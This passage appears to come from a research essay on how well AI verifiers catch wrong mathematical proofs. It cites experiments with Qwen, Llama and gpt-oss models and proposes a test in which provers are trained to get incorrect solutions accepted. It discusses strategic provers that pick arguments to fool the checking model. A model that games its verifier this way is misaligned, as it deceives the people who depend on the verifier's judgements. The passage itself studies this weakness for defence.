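How often a verifier catches errors depends heavily on which model made them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B (2024), but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong solution per problem from each model, so the verifier was checking solutions to the same problems in both cases, with the same ability to solve them.

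According to a second model that classified the errors, weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic mistakes or failed to give a final answer. Stronger models more often overlooked a case early on and then reasoned consistently from there. A verifier can reject a self-contradictory solution without knowing anything about the right answer, but to reject a consistent one it has to notice the overlooked case. Stronger models may also have shared the verifier's wrong answers more often, which would make their mistakes harder to catch for a verifier that checks by solving the problem itself.

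The First Proof referees encountered the same kind of error in AI-written mathematics, but no experiment compared what they could check with what they could solve. OpenAI's manuscripts from October 2026 would be hard to use for such a comparison. Where Lean hasn't checked the main result, researchers have no independent record of which proofs are right, so they couldn't score readers' verdicts the way these experiments score models' verdicts.

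Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for wrong solutions rose from 32% to 83% just because a better solver had written them, although nobody in the experiments was trying to fool it. A prover that chose its arguments for their effect on the verifier could presumably get even more wrong solutions accepted. Sedoc and colleagues say that their method assumes a prover that honestly defends its best answer, and that a strategic prover could defeat the method.

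Repeating a check and taking a majority vote may not help much either. When Pandit and colleagues combined up to 16 quick judgements by gpt-oss-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, the vote was hardly better than a single judgement. The model apparently tended to miss the same errors each time. A prover could exploit such errors even if they are rare in an ordinary sample. Letting the model reason for longer before a single judgement raised its score on individual steps from about 60 to 71 out of 100. Longer reasoning probably also makes the model a better solver, so this result doesn't show whether the improvement came from better checking or better solving.

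A more direct test of premise 3 would use problems that a verifier fails to solve in many attempts, such as the 64 that Zhou and colleagues allowed. Researchers would train one prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts and another to write incorrect solutions that it accepts. If the verifier continued to accept the correct solutions and reject the incorrect ones for the right reasons, its robustness would be unlikely to come from already knowing the answers. If it failed, the cause could be its training or the form of the solutions, and a better verifier might still succeed without being able to solve the problems. Kirchner and colleagues trained both kinds of prover, but they used grade-school problems and didn't limit the test to those the verifier couldn't solve.
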